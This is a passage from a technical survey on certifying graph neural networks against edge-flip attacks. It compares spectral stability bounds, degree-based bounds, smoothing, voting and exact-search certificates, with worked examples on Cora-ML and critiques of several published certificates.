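With symmetric degree normalisation, $\|S\|_2\le1$ and $\|\tilde S\|_2\le1$ on any graph. Each term then has norm at most $\|\Delta\|_2$, and adding up the powers gives

$$\|h(\tilde S)-h(S)\|_2\le\Big(\sum_{k\ge1}k\,|c_k|\Big)\|\Delta\|_2.$$

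*On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring* (Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, 2020) proves this bound using a lemma from Levie and colleagues. The bound holds for changes of any size.

Without normalisation, the bound quickly gets looser. If both matrices have norms up to $M$, the factor for $k$ steps is $kM^{k-1}$ instead of $k$. A single node with 100 neighbours gives the plain adjacency matrix a norm of at least 10, so the factor for two steps rises from 2 to at least 20.

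The bound also depends on how one writes the filter. *Convex–Concave Quadratic Spectral Filtering for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses the normalised Laplacian $L=I-S$, whose norm can reach 2. For the filter $a_0I+a_1L+a_2L^2$ it proves a change of at most

$$\|\Delta\|_2\left(|a_1|+4|a_2|+|a_2|\,\|\Delta\|_2\right).$$

This bound also holds for changes of any size, because the proof keeps the squared term. But for two steps of message passing, $S^2=I-2L+L^2$, its factor is at least 6 when the polynomial is written in $L$, compared with 2 when it is written in $S$.

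For PageRank, subtracting the two inverses gives

$$h(\tilde S)-h(S)=(1-\alpha)\,(I-\alpha\tilde S)^{-1}\,\alpha\Delta\,(I-\alpha S)^{-1}.$$

Each inverse has norm at most $1/(1-\alpha)$, so

$$\|h(\tilde S)-h(S)\|_2\le\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\|\Delta\|_2.$$

Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021), in *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters*, prove an equivalent result for the low-pass filter $(I+aL)^{-1}$, which is the PageRank filter when $a=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. The constant $a$ is 5.67 at $\alpha=0.85$ and 0.43 at $\alpha=0.3$.

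At $\alpha=0.85$, the linear bound is useful only when $\|\Delta\|_2$ is small. The filter's eigenvalues always lie between $(1-\alpha)/(1+\alpha)=0.08$ and 1, so no attack can change the filter by more than 0.92. The linear bound improves on this only if $\|\Delta\|_2$ is below 0.16, and changing the single edge b–z makes it larger than that.

In the PPNP variant that Bojchevski and Günnemann certify, the propagation matrix is not symmetric, and its spectral norm can exceed 1. Its rows still sum to 1, so the same derivation works with the largest absolute row sum in place of the spectral norm.

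### Through the layers of a network

Take an $L$-layer graph convolutional network without biases, $X^{(l)}=\sigma(S\,X^{(l-1)}W^{(l)})$ with $X^{(0)}=X$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. Suppose that $\sigma$ is non-expansive, meaning that it never increases the distance between two inputs, and that it maps zero to zero. ReLU does both. Let $e_l=\|\tilde X^{(l)}-X^{(l)}\|_F$ be the total change after layer $l$, where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The message-passing step then contributes a new error and passes on the old one:

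$$\tilde S\tilde X^{(l-1)}-SX^{(l-1)}=\Delta X^{(l-1)}+\tilde S\left(\tilde X^{(l-1)}-X^{(l-1)}\right).$$

Since $\tilde S$ and $\sigma$ do not enlarge anything,

$$e_l\le\|W^{(l)}\|_2\left(\|\Delta\|_2\,\|X^{(l-1)}\|_F+e_{l-1}\right).$$

The clean representations satisfy $\|X^{(l-1)}\|_F\le\|X\|_F\prod_{j<l}\|W^{(j)}\|_2$. Starting from $e_0=0$, every layer therefore adds the same amount to the final bound:

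$$\|\tilde X^{(L)}-X^{(L)}\|_F\le L\,\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W^{(l)}\|_2\Big)\,\|X\|_F\,\|\Delta\|_2.$$

Kenlay and colleagues prove this bound by induction for features whose columns have length 1. Biases cancel in the difference between the two outputs, but they can make the representations larger than the limit given by the product of the weight norms. In that case, a defender can use the layer-by-layer inequality with the norms measured on the clean graph, which also gives a tighter bound.

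For a two-layer network on the largest component of Cora-ML, with weight norms of 2, feature vectors of length 1 and $\|\Delta\|_2=0.1$, $\|X\|_F=\sqrt{2810}\approx53$ and the output can change by up to 2 × 4 × 53 × 0.1 ≈ 42. This limit covers all nodes together, but the formula allows the whole change to fall on one node. Much of the looseness comes from $\|X\|_F$, which includes nodes far from the changed edges. In the first layer, only nodes with a changed edge weight contribute to $\Delta X$. If there are 14 such nodes, $\sqrt{14}\approx3.7$ can replace 53 for that layer.

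Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that such worst-case bounds can be overly pessimistic, and calculate the average change instead. For a filter change $M=h(\tilde S)-h(S)$ and random node values $x$,

$$\mathbb E\,\|Mx\|_2^2=\mathrm{tr}(MKM^\top),$$

where $K_{uv}$ is the average product of the values at $u$ and $v$. When the filter is the plain adjacency matrix, the formula separates into a contribution from each changed edge and extra terms for edges that share a node. Flips at the same node can therefore reinforce one another, as in the worst case, but whether they do depends on how the features correlate.

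To see how much this matters, they changed 5% of the edges in test compounds from MUTAG and classified them with a trained graph convolutional network:

| Choice of edges | Accuracy | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 70.0% | – |
| random | 73.2% | 2.24 |
| largest worst-case change | 69.2% | 1.95 |
| largest average change | 42.9% | 3.09 |

The edges chosen for their worst-case effect changed the output less than random edges did. Real features rarely resemble the vector that $\Delta$ stretches most, so the spectral norm poorly predicts the actual change in the output. The average change is a better predictor, but it is not a certificate, because the change for an individual input can exceed it.

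### Bounds from node degrees

For one given attack, a computer can calculate $\|\Delta\|_2$ directly. A certificate needs a limit that covers every allowed attack, and node degrees can provide one. The starting point is that the spectral norm of a symmetric matrix never exceeds its largest absolute row sum. For normalisation without self-loops, Kenlay and colleagues write the row sum for node $u$ exactly:

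$$\sum_{v\ \text{deleted}}\frac1{\sqrt{d_ud_v}}+\sum_{v\ \text{added}}\frac1{\sqrt{d'_ud'_v}}+\sum_{v\ \text{kept}}\left|\frac1{\sqrt{d_ud_v}}-\frac1{\sqrt{d'_ud'_v}}\right|.$$

Here $d$ and $d'$ are the numbers of neighbours before and after the attack. To simplify this, let $\delta_u$ and $\delta'_u$ be the smallest degree among $u$'s neighbours before and after, and let $\beta_u$ be the largest relative change in degree among $u$ and its neighbours. If $u$ loses $r_u^-$ edges and gains $r_u^+$, the theorem states that

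$$\|\Delta\|_2\le\max_u\left\{\frac{r_u^-}{\sqrt{d_u\delta_u}}+\frac{r_u^+}{\sqrt{d'_u\delta'_u}}+\frac{\beta_u}{1-\beta_u}\cdot\frac{d_u-r_u^-}{\sqrt{d_u\delta_u}}\right\}.$$

Suppose every node has five neighbours and the attacker deletes one edge whose endpoints share no neighbours. The theorem gives a bound of 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.40. The exact row sum is 0.29, and the true norm is 0.21.

The theorem requires $\beta_u<1$ at every node $u$ and no isolated nodes before or after the attack, so no node may double its degree or lose its last edge. In a citation graph, this means that a paper with a single neighbour can neither gain nor lose an edge, which excludes many of the attacks that matter most when the graph is sparse.

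The bound is much better when degrees stay fixed. In a double rewiring, the attacker deletes the edges $u$–$v$ and $u'$–$v'$ and adds $u$–$u'$ and $v$–$v'$. If $R_u$ of these operations involve node $u$, Kenlay and colleagues show that, with self-loops,

$$\|\Delta\|_2\le\max_u\frac{2R_u}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(\delta_u+1)}},$$

where $\delta_u$ is now the smallest degree among the nodes that $u$ gains or loses as neighbours. For one rewiring among four nodes with five neighbours each, this gives 1/3, which is exactly the true norm. With 99 neighbours each, it gives 0.02.

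Both results imply that filters are most stable when the changes are spread out and fall on well-connected nodes. Kenlay and colleagues confirmed this on random graphs of 100 nodes, using the equivalent of PageRank with $\alpha=0.5$ and making a number of edge changes equal to 10% of the edges in each graph. An attack guided by gradients instead targeted nodes with few neighbours and tended to place its changes next to one another. The bound performed poorly on graphs with a few large hubs and many small nodes, and even the step from $\|\Delta\|_2$ to the filter overestimated the change by a factor of at least 1.5.

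A lemma in *ASEHybrid* (2026) states that if the ratio between the largest and smallest degrees is bounded, changing $K$ edges moves the self-loop matrix by at most a constant times $K/d_{\min}$. The lemma does not give the constant's value, which a certificate would need.

### Stability theorems that factor out node order

Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, developed a broader theory, aimed at graphs that people estimate from data or that change over time, rather than at deliberate attacks. They compare two graphs only after renumbering the nodes of one to match the other as closely as possible. If $P$ is the best renumbering, they measure what remains in one of two ways:

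$$P^\top\tilde SP=S+E\quad\text{(absolute)},\qquad P^\top\tilde SP=S+ES+SE\quad\text{(relative)}.$$

In the relative model, weakly connected parts of the graph change less than strongly connected ones. The model therefore suits errors in estimated edge weights but not edge flips. For example, if the node numbering stays fixed, no choice of $E$ can create an edge between two isolated nodes in the plain adjacency matrix.

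Each model has a matching condition on the filter. A Lipschitz filter has a frequency response whose slope never exceeds a constant $C$. For an integral Lipschitz filter, the limit on the slope tightens as the eigenvalue grows:

$$|h'(\lambda)|\le C\quad\text{(Lipschitz)},\qquad |\lambda\,h'(\lambda)|\le C\quad\text{(integral Lipschitz)}.$$

With $n$ nodes and $\|E\|_2\le\varepsilon$, Gama and colleagues prove that the filter changes by at most

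$$C(1+\delta\sqrt n)\,\varepsilon+O(\varepsilon^2)$$

for Lipschitz filters under absolute changes, and by at most

$$2C(1+\delta\sqrt n)\,\varepsilon+O(\varepsilon^2)$$

for integral Lipschitz filters under relative changes. The symbol $O(\varepsilon^2)$ stands for a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon^2$. For a network with $L$ layers and $F$ features in each hidden layer, the leading term grows by a factor of $LF^{L-1}$, or 128 for two layers with 64 features.

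*Graph Neural Networks* (Ruiz, Gama and Ribeiro, 2020) restates the relative version with $\frac12(SE+ES)$. This doubles $E$ for the same change to the graph, so the bound no longer has the factor of 2. Values of $\varepsilon$ from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

The number $\delta$ measures how far the eigenvectors of $E$ differ from those of $S$. If they coincide, $\delta=0$ and the change only shifts the eigenvalue of each pattern. Otherwise, the change also mixes the patterns. The proof adds up the errors from this mixing pattern by pattern, which produces the factor $\sqrt n$. In general, $\delta$ is only guaranteed to be at most 8, so for the 2,810 nodes of Cora-ML's largest component, the factor in brackets can be as large as 425. For a single message-passing step with the node order fixed, the true change is only $\|\Delta\|_2$.

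In return, $C$ can be smaller than the sum $\sum k|c_k|$ in the polynomial bound. For example, for $h(\lambda)=4\lambda^3-3\lambda$ on eigenvalues between −1 and 1, $C$ is 9 and the sum is 15.

Gama and colleagues also prove a version without $\delta\sqrt n$ for relative changes in which $E$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Under this condition, all edge weights grow or shrink by nearly the same proportion, so this version does not cover an attacker who adds or deletes individual edges.

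### Stability against telling patterns apart

The integral Lipschitz condition restricts the choice of filter, because it forces the filter to be nearly flat at large eigenvalues. Suppose all edge weights grow by 1%. An eigenvalue of 0.1 moves to 0.101, and an eigenvalue of 10 moves to 10.1. A filter with slope 1 at both points changes by 0.001 at the small eigenvalue and by 0.1 at the large one, while an integral Lipschitz filter changes by at most about $0.01C$ at either.

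A flat filter cannot separate patterns with nearby eigenvalues. The response of an integral Lipschitz filter can differ by up to $0.69C$ between eigenvalues of 0.1 and 0.2, but by only up to $0.01C$ between 9.9 and 10, which are the same distance apart. A linear filter therefore cannot both separate patterns with large eigenvalues (high frequencies) and remain stable when the weights change.

Gama and colleagues argue that the activation functions in a graph neural network reduce this trade-off. On two linked nodes, the Laplacian has eigenvalue 0 for the pattern (1, 1) and 2 for (1, −1). ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which is the sum of half of each pattern. Part of the high-frequency information is now at eigenvalue 0, where a stable filter can use it.

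One experiment predicted ratings for *Star Wars* on a graph of 1,582 films, with edges between films that users rated similarly. A penalty during training kept one network's filters integral Lipschitz. Estimating the graph from less data changed this network's output about a tenth as much as that of an ordinary graph neural network, at nearly the same prediction error (0.83 against 0.84). The theoretical bounds were far above the measured changes.

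In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints* (2021), Arghal, Lei and Saeedi Bidokhti replace the penalty with constraints on the frequency response. For a family of graphs, they enforce the constraints at randomly sampled eigenvalues, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. *Stabilizing Filters for Graph Signal Generation* (2026) still uses relative changes and integral Lipschitz filters, applying them to a model that generates data on graphs.

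### Which bounds a certificate can use

A certificate has to compare a numerical bound with the margin of a particular node, so the node's identity matters. Gama and colleagues' distance between graphs allows the nodes to be renumbered. If an attacker exchanges the neighbours of two accounts, this distance is zero, although the accounts keep their own features and both predictions may flip. This is easy to fix because their proof also works with the original numbering.

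The remainder is a more serious obstacle. Take the filter $S^2$, where $S$ is the plain adjacency matrix, and two nodes without an edge, so that $S=0$. Adding the edge changes the filter from zero to $\tilde S^2=\Delta^2$, which is the identity matrix, a change of 1 in spectral norm. The terms linear in $\Delta$ are $S\Delta+\Delta S=0$, so the whole change comes from $\Delta^2$. A theorem that leaves such terms in $O(\varepsilon^2)$ describes what happens as changes become very small, but an edge flip has a fixed size.

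| Result | Factors out node order | Drops higher-order terms | Further limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weyl's inequality | yes, as eigenvalues do not depend on it | no | says nothing about eigenvectors |
| Kenlay and colleagues, polynomial filters and networks | no | no | norms of at most 1 |
| Kenlay and colleagues, PageRank-type filter | no | no | symmetric normalisation |
| Kenlay and colleagues, rewiring | no | no | all degrees stay the same |
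| Kenlay and colleagues, additions and deletions | no | no | no isolated nodes, no doubled degrees |
| Gama and colleagues, absolute changes | yes | yes | Lipschitz filters |
| Gama and colleagues, relative changes, both versions | yes | yes | integral Lipschitz filters |
| Gama and colleagues, networks | yes | yes | as for their filters |

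## When a spectral bound certifies a prediction

To turn a spectral bound into a certificate, a defender compares it with the margin. In a PageRank network, the margins against one rival class are $m=h(S)\,s$, where $s$ holds each node's score difference between the two classes. An attack changes any node's margin by at most $\|h(\tilde S)-h(S)\|_2\,\|s\|_2$. With the bound for the PageRank filter, the prediction for node $t$ is therefore safe if, for every rival,

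$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\|s\|_2\,\max_{\tilde A\in\mathcal Q}\|\Delta\|_2<m(t).$$

For a graph convolutional network, let $B$ bound the Frobenius norm of the change in the whole output over every allowed graph. The margin $m(t)$ is the difference between two entries of a node's output, so it changes by at most $\sqrt2\,B$, and the test becomes $\sqrt2\,B<m(t)$.

### The test on Cora-ML

Cora-ML has 2,995 nodes. With $\alpha=0.85$ and score differences of size 1, $\|s\|_2=\sqrt{2995}\approx54.7$, and the left side of the test is $5.67\times54.7\times\|\Delta\|_2\approx310\,\|\Delta\|_2$. Even a margin of 1 passes the test only if $\|\Delta\|_2$ is below about 0.003.

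Deleting an edge between two nodes with six neighbours each removes a matrix entry of 1/7, or about 0.14. The spectral norm is never smaller than the largest entry, so it exceeds the permitted value by a factor of more than 40. If both endpoints had the same number of neighbours, each would need over 300 for the deletion to pass the test. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.3 raises the permitted norm to 0.043, which is still below 0.14.

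The exact change in the margins shows where the bound loses so much:

$$\tilde m-m=\alpha\,(I-\alpha\tilde S)^{-1}\,\Delta\,m.$$

The inverse has norm at most $1/(1-\alpha)$, so no margin changes by more than $\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\|\Delta m\|_2$. Only nodes with a changed edge weight contribute to $\Delta m$. For the deletion above there are 12 of them if the endpoints share no neighbours. If all 12 have six neighbours, the limits are:

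| What the bound uses | Limit at $\alpha=0.85$ | Limit at $\alpha=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| all nodes, score differences of size 1 | 53 | 4.0 |
| the 12 affected nodes, margins of size 1 with any sign | 1.8 | 0.14 |
| the 12 affected nodes, all margins equal to +1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |

The bound in the first row includes every score in the graph, as if one deletion could affect them all. At $\alpha=0.85$ this bound exceeds 50, the most that an attack of any size could achieve with these scores. The second row leaves out the unaffected nodes but is still based on the most harmful combination of signs. The third row uses the actual margins. Since the affected nodes all support the same class, deleting one link between them does little damage, and a prediction with a margin of 1 is now certified at either value of $\alpha$.

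If the attacker can only delete edges and every affected node is at least $k$ steps from the target, the limit is also multiplied by $\alpha^k$. At two steps, this reduces it to 9% of its value for $\alpha=0.3$, but only to 72% for $\alpha=0.85$.

These tighter limits depend on which edges change. For a budget of one deletion, a program can check all 8,416 edges in turn. Larger budgets need a general limit on $\|\Delta m\|_2$, which makes the bound somewhat looser again.

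### Choosing a better norm

The factor of 54.7 comes from the spectral norm, which measures all nodes together. For the PPNP variant of Bojchevski and Günnemann, the bound can use the largest absolute row sum instead, and the number of nodes drops out. Deleting $b_u$ of the $d_u$ edges that leave node $u$ changes its row by $2b_u/d_u$ in total, so every margin changes by at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\;\max_u\frac{2b_u}{d_u}\;\max_u|s_u|.$$

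Suppose the attacker may delete one edge at every node that has at least two, and no score difference exceeds 1. At $\alpha=0.3$ the limit is 0.43, so every prediction with a larger margin is safe, even if the attacker deletes an edge at every such node. At $\alpha=0.85$ the limit is 5.67, which certifies no predictions. Policy iteration gives the exact answer for this model within seconds, so the formula is mainly useful as a quick first check.

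### Weights, filters and whole-graph outputs

In a network with several layers, the bound also contains the product of the weight norms. In the two-layer example in the previous section, the total change could be at most 42, so the bound would certify a prediction only if its margin exceeded about 60.

Whether the test certifies a prediction depends on how close the real representations come to the largest stretch that the norms allow. Shrinking the weights does not help. In a ReLU network without biases, halving the weights of one layer halves both the bound and every margin, so the test gives the same result.

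*Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes pushing each weight matrix towards orthonormality during training. An orthonormal matrix has norm 1 and stretches every direction it passes on by the same factor, so the product of norms overstates the possible change in output by less. The extra computation per layer grows with the cube of the number of hidden values but does not depend on the graph's size.

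When attacks changed 10% of the edges, Abbahaddou and colleagues' network had the highest accuracy in 8 of 12 tests. But under one attack on PubMed it reached only 71.8%, while the defence GNNGuard reached 84.8%. These tests measured accuracy under particular attacks. For certified accuracy, they considered feature changes and used randomised smoothing instead of their own bound.

Like lowering $\alpha$, constraining the filter tightens the bound, but it limits which patterns the network can distinguish. Normalisation also affects how tight the bound is. A graph isomorphism network sums the representations of each node's neighbours without normalising them. *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs* (2026) gives a closed-form bound for such a network under $B$ edge flips. The bound depends only on the original graph, the budget and the trained weights, so a defender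 can compute it before any attack. But it contains a factor that can grow rapidly with depth and with the highest degree in the graph, and the paper notes that the bound is valid but not necessarily tight.

The bound is less loose when a network classifies whole graphs by averaging its output over $n$ nodes. The average changes by at most $1/\sqrt n$ times the Frobenius limit, which cancels the $\sqrt n$ in $\|X\|_F$ when all feature vectors have length 1. With the same weights and $\|\Delta\|_2=0.1$, the required margin falls from 60 to about 1.1 and no longer depends on the size of the graph. If the network adds up the outputs instead, the limit grows in proportion to $n$.

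### A published certificate with two branches

*Adaptive Branch Specialization in Spectral-Spatial Graph Neural Networks for Certified Robustness* (Choi, Choi and Kim, 2025) states a certificate for SpecSphere, a network with two branches. One branch applies a polynomial graph filter and is trained against edge flips. The other uses attention and is trained against changed features. A learned gate $g$ between 0 and 1 mixes their outputs, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, as $gZ_1+(1-g)Z_2$.

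For $p$ flipped edges and unchanged features, the theorem limits the change in any output value to

$$(1+L_{\text{gate}})\,(B_1+B_2)\,\sqrt{2p},$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ measure how sensitive the branches are to edge changes, and $L_{\text{gate}}$ does the same for the gate. The paper declares a prediction safe if this number is below the margin.

The formula is very loose. For a filter of order $K$, $B_1$ contains the factor $2^{K+1}-1$. With $K=2$ and all other norms equal to 1, $B_1+B_2=7+1=8$ and $L_{\text{gate}}=2$, so one flipped edge gives a limit of 34. By the same calculation, no output value could exceed 1, so no margin would be nearly large enough to certify a prediction.

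The proof also has two gaps. First, it bounds the difference between the branches by the size of the attack, as if the branches agreed on the clean graph, but the training loss is designed to keep them apart at some nodes. This matters because a shift in the gate changes the output by the shift times that difference. If the branches give 3 and −3 at a node, and an attack moves the gate from 0.5 to 0.6 without changing either branch, the output moves from 0 to 0.6. Second, the proof drops products of two small changes, which is not justified because an edge flip has a fixed size.

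Three further steps need repair:

- The gate also receives gradients of the loss as input, and $L_{\text{gate}}$ leaves them out. In a ReLU network these gradients can jump when a neuron switches on or off.
- The proof combines a spectral norm with the largest feature value. A matrix of spectral norm 1 can turn 2,708 ones, one for each node in Cora, into a value of 52, so a factor of up to $\sqrt n$ is missing.
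- If every class score can change by some amount, the margin can change by twice that amount. The final linear classifier may enlarge the change further.

Choi and colleagues write that SpecSphere offers tighter certified robustness on real benchmarks, but they report no certified ratio or certified accuracy. They instead report accuracy under random edge deletion and particular attacks. On Cora, for example, a version with adversarial training was 75.0% accurate when an attack changed 5% of the edges, compared with 60.0% without adversarial training.

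### Guarantees on average or with high probability

Other results replace "every allowed graph" with a probability. They answer different questions, depending on what is random.

Abbahaddou and colleagues define a network's vulnerability as the probability that a random graph within the budget moves the output by more than a threshold $\sigma$. A small probability does not certify a prediction, because an attacker can choose a harmful graph however rare it is. If exactly one of the 4.48 million possible one-edge changes to Cora-ML flips a prediction, a random draw has a probability of about 0.0000002 of selecting it. The paper's lemma that expected robustness implies "worst-case" robustness only compares probabilities, so it does not rule out a harmful graph.

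The theorem for edge changes starts from a worst-case limit $B$ on the change in the output. It then uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its mean, to show that the vulnerability (the probability that the output moves by more than $\sigma$) is at most $B/\sigma$. This step adds no information to the worst-case bound. If $B$ is below $\sigma$, the output can never move by more than $\sigma$, so the probability is already known to be zero. If $B$ is above $\sigma$, then $B/\sigma$ exceeds 1 and doesn't restrict the probability at all.

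That worst-case bound is also looser than the one Kenlay and colleagues proved. For two layers with weight norms of 2, its factor is 36, while theirs is 8. The definition is more useful for measurement, because random sampling can estimate the vulnerability of any architecture. These estimates help compare models that face accidental errors.

The guarantee of Arghal and colleagues depends on the number $M$ of eigenvalues sampled at random for training. For a filter with $K$ coefficients, the limit on the frequency response holds for at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of the eigenvalue distribution, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

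$$M\ge\frac4\epsilon\left(K\ln\frac{12}{\epsilon}+\ln\frac2\delta\right).$$

With $K=5$, $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, this takes about 2,600 samples. The remaining 5% may violate the limit, and an attacker can look for a graph with eigenvalues there. For a trained polynomial filter, a defender can avoid this uncertainty by computing the maximum over the whole interval of possible eigenvalues, since a polynomial has only a few peaks. Even then, a limit on the filter's slope gives a stability theorem with an unspecified remainder rather than a certificate.

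Arghal and colleagues tested the method only on noisy node values. In one experiment, a network steered a flock of agents whose communication graph kept changing. The constraint kept control stable under noise that the network had not seen in training. A guarantee for most eigenvalues is reasonable for this kind of problem, where the graph varies but no adversary chooses it.

Only the node features are random in Zhang and colleagues' formula for the average change in a single filter's output. By Markov's inequality, the change is less than ten times its root mean square with probability at least 99%. This guarantee does not cover an attacker who sees the features before choosing the edges.

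The published bound for networks with several layers needs a correction. Its proof assumes that the squared length of a sum of two vectors is at most the sum of their squared lengths, which is false when the vectors point the same way. Suppose two nodes with values of equal size share an edge whose weight drops from 1 to 0.9. After two layers whose own weights are 1, the output is 0.81 times what it was, so the squared change is 0.036 times the squared input. The published bound allows only 0.020. Multiplying the bound by the number of layers corrects the error.

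The analysis is better suited to finding damaging edges. On Cora, Zhang and colleagues used it to choose 1,000 edge changes, which reduced the accuracy of a graph convolutional network only from 80.1% to 77.9%, but that of a simplified graph isomorphism network from 74.9% to 56.7%. The worst-case bounds are loosest for networks like the second, which do not normalise their sums.

### Computing cost and one bound for all nodes

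The bounds need only the spectral norm of each matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. Computing all the eigenvalues takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, or about $2.7\times10^{10}$ for Cora-ML and $5\times10^{15}$ for the 169,343 nodes of OGB-arxiv. Power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix, needs only about 19,000 multiplications per round on the largest component of Cora-ML. But it approaches the norm from below, and a certificate needs an upper bound. The largest absolute row sum gives one in a single pass over the edges.

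The defender computes the weight norms once, then tests each node with one comparison per rival class. The test uses no sampling, so it has no error rate, and the radius isn't limited by a sample count.

Because the bound covers the total change over all nodes, it can also give a collective certificate. Suppose there are only two classes, and let $B$ now limit the change in the vector of all margins. Flipping the prediction for node $t$ uses up at least $m(t)^2$ of the squared total, so the flipped nodes must satisfy

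$$\sum_{t\ \text{flipped}}m(t)^2\le B^2.$$

In the table above, the whole-graph limit at $\alpha=0.3$ was 4.0, which is too large to certify any single node with a margin of 1. But if every margin is at least 0.5, each flip accounts for at least $0.5^2 = 0.25$ of the squared limit, $4.0^2 = 16$, so at most 64 of the 2,995 predictions can change. The same count holds for many such deletions at once if the sets of affected nodes do not overlap, because $\|\Delta\|_2$ then stays the same. At $\alpha=0.85$, the same calculation certifies no predictions.

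## How strong and how costly the certificates are in practice

Spectral bounds cost almost nothing to compute, but they certify almost nothing on a citation graph. Exact search gives the best possible answer but can take exponentially long. The other families fall between these extremes:

| Family | Threat model | Models covered | Guarantee | Retraining | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
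| Smoothing with edge noise | added and deleted edges anywhere, evasion | any | probabilistic | optional, but accuracy is often poor without it | one model run per sample; random edges grow with the square of the number of nodes |
| Smoothing with node deletion | injected nodes with a limited number of edges | message passing | probabilistic | once for evasion, once per sample for poisoning | one run or one training per sample |
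| Voting with one model | edges and injected nodes, evasion | any for edges, message passing for nodes | deterministic | usual, on parts of the graph | one run per part, with at least two parts per certified change |
| Voting with separate models | edges, in some versions injected nodes, poisoning | as above | deterministic | one training per part | one training per part; predicting extra edges adds time that grows with the graph |
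| Policy iteration | edges with local budgets, evasion | PageRank-based | exact | none | a few linear systems per pair of classes |
| Relaxed optimisation | edges, evasion | mostly graph convolutional | deterministic, but misses some safe predictions | none | optimisation problems that grow with the nodes and changeable edges |
| Exact search | edges from a chosen list, evasion | message passing with sums, means or maxima | exact | none | can double with each changeable edge |
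| Spectral bounds | edges, measured by a norm, evasion | graph filters and some networks | deterministic, but very loose | none | about one pass over the edges |

According to Li and Wang, smoothing uses up to 100,000 samples and voting uses no more than 100 parts. This explains most of the difference in speed. The exact search by Lu and colleagues takes up to about $L|V|^2$ steps to bound every value once, for $L$ layers and $|V|$ nodes. With $m$ changeable edges, the search may have to repeat this up to about $2^m$ times.

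### Why figures from different papers rarely compare

The same budget of ten can describe very different attackers. Smoothing with edge noise allows all ten changes at one node, while Hojny and colleagues allowed at most five changes per node. In Li and Wang's node-based voting, one unit of budget lets an attacker inject a node with any number of edges, whereas injected nodes in the experiments on node-aware bi-smoothing had at most five edges.

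Some papers report the certified ratio, which is the share $q$ of predictions that have a certificate, and others report certified accuracy. Neither determines the other. If clean accuracy is $a$, certified accuracy can be anywhere from $\max(0,\,q+a-1)$ to $\min(q,a)$. For example, a network with 80% clean accuracy and a certified ratio of 63% has a certified accuracy between 43% and 63%.

In many experiments, the model trains on the whole clean graph, including the nodes it will later classify. Lai and colleagues warn that such a model can look perfectly robust because it has memorized the clean graph, even though its robustness on new nodes is unknown.

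The same name can refer to different data sets. "MUTAG" is a set of 188 compounds with about 18 atoms each in the experiments of Lu and colleagues, but 4,337 compounds with about 30 atoms each in those of Li and Wang. Base networks can also differ. Gosch and colleagues compared ST-GPA with PGNNCert on identical data splits, but their base network had two layers, while PGNNCert's had three layers and skip connections.

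### The accuracy of a model that ignores edges

If a network ignores edges, its certified accuracy against edge changes equals its clean accuracy at every budget, with no need for sampling, partitioning or proofs. A defender who cares only about edge changes would do better to drop the edges than to use a defence with a lower certified accuracy. The same holds for injected nodes, as long as they don't enter the training data.

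The edge-free baseline is easy to compute, because it is a graph convolutional network run on the graph with its edges removed. It has to use the same training nodes as the defence, since its accuracy depends on the number of training labels.

On some graphs, a certificate can improve only slightly on the edge-free baseline. Gosch and colleagues measured the clean accuracy of three graph neural networks, and APPNP was the most accurate on all four of their main graphs. APPNP beat the edge-free network by 11 points on Cora-ML, 16 on Cora and 14 on PubMed, but by only 2 on Citeseer. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so no certificate for these models could beat the baseline by more than these margins, even at a budget of one edge.

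Several published results look weak by this standard. On Cora-ML, Li and Wang's two voting methods had clean accuracies of 70% and 68% with a graph convolutional network, while the edge-free network of Gosch and colleagues reached 74%. On Citeseer, the voting methods had 65% and 67%, and the edge-free network had 70%. The two papers used different test nodes, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence, but these results give no indication that the voting methods' structural guarantees are useful. Smoothing with separate noise certified 49% of Cora-ML's test nodes as correct against 20 deletions, and repairing the noisy graphs raised this to 61%. Both figures are far below 74%, though an edge-free network might also score lower than that on the split used there.

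The baseline is useful for deciding whether to adopt a defence, but it matters less when checking a model already in use. If exact search shows that deleting one edge flips a fraud detector's decision, the owner needs to know, however well an edge-free detector would have done.

### How far attacks and certificates are apart

A model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the best known attack. The gap between the two may come from a loose certificate, a weak attack, or both, and its size doesn't show which.

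Exact search nearly closes this gap on small problems. On Cora with sum aggregation, RobLight left only 0.1% of cases open.

The gap between measured and certified accuracy is much wider for smoothing and voting against poisoning. For node-aware bi-smoothing with fifty injected nodes, measured accuracy is 76.2% and certified accuracy is 2.1%. PGNNCert kept 66.1% accuracy under 40 changes, although its vote over 60 parts cannot certify that many.

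These attacks were probably too weak. An attacker using the usual gradient methods against a vote over separately trained networks would have to trace each edge's effect through the partition and then through the training of every network. Gosch and colleagues know of no established way to do this.

Some of the gap comes from the certificates. Lee and colleagues showed this for smoothing in an experiment on images of digits. For voting, Gosch and colleagues cite image experiments with poisoned labels in which the certificate was too cautious with few parts but nearly tight with many. They expect the same for graphs, but nobody can check this without better attacks.

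Attack results and certificates from the same paper may not be comparable either. Lai and colleagues report that AuditVotes kept 83.3% accuracy on Cora-ML when attackers could change five edges per node. That is higher than the 75% to 79% clean accuracy of its repair step in the certification tests, so the two experiments evidently used different nodes or settings.

*Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (Wang, Pang and Dong, 2023) shows that certified radii can also help an attacker by revealing which nodes are weakest.

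### When the right answer should change

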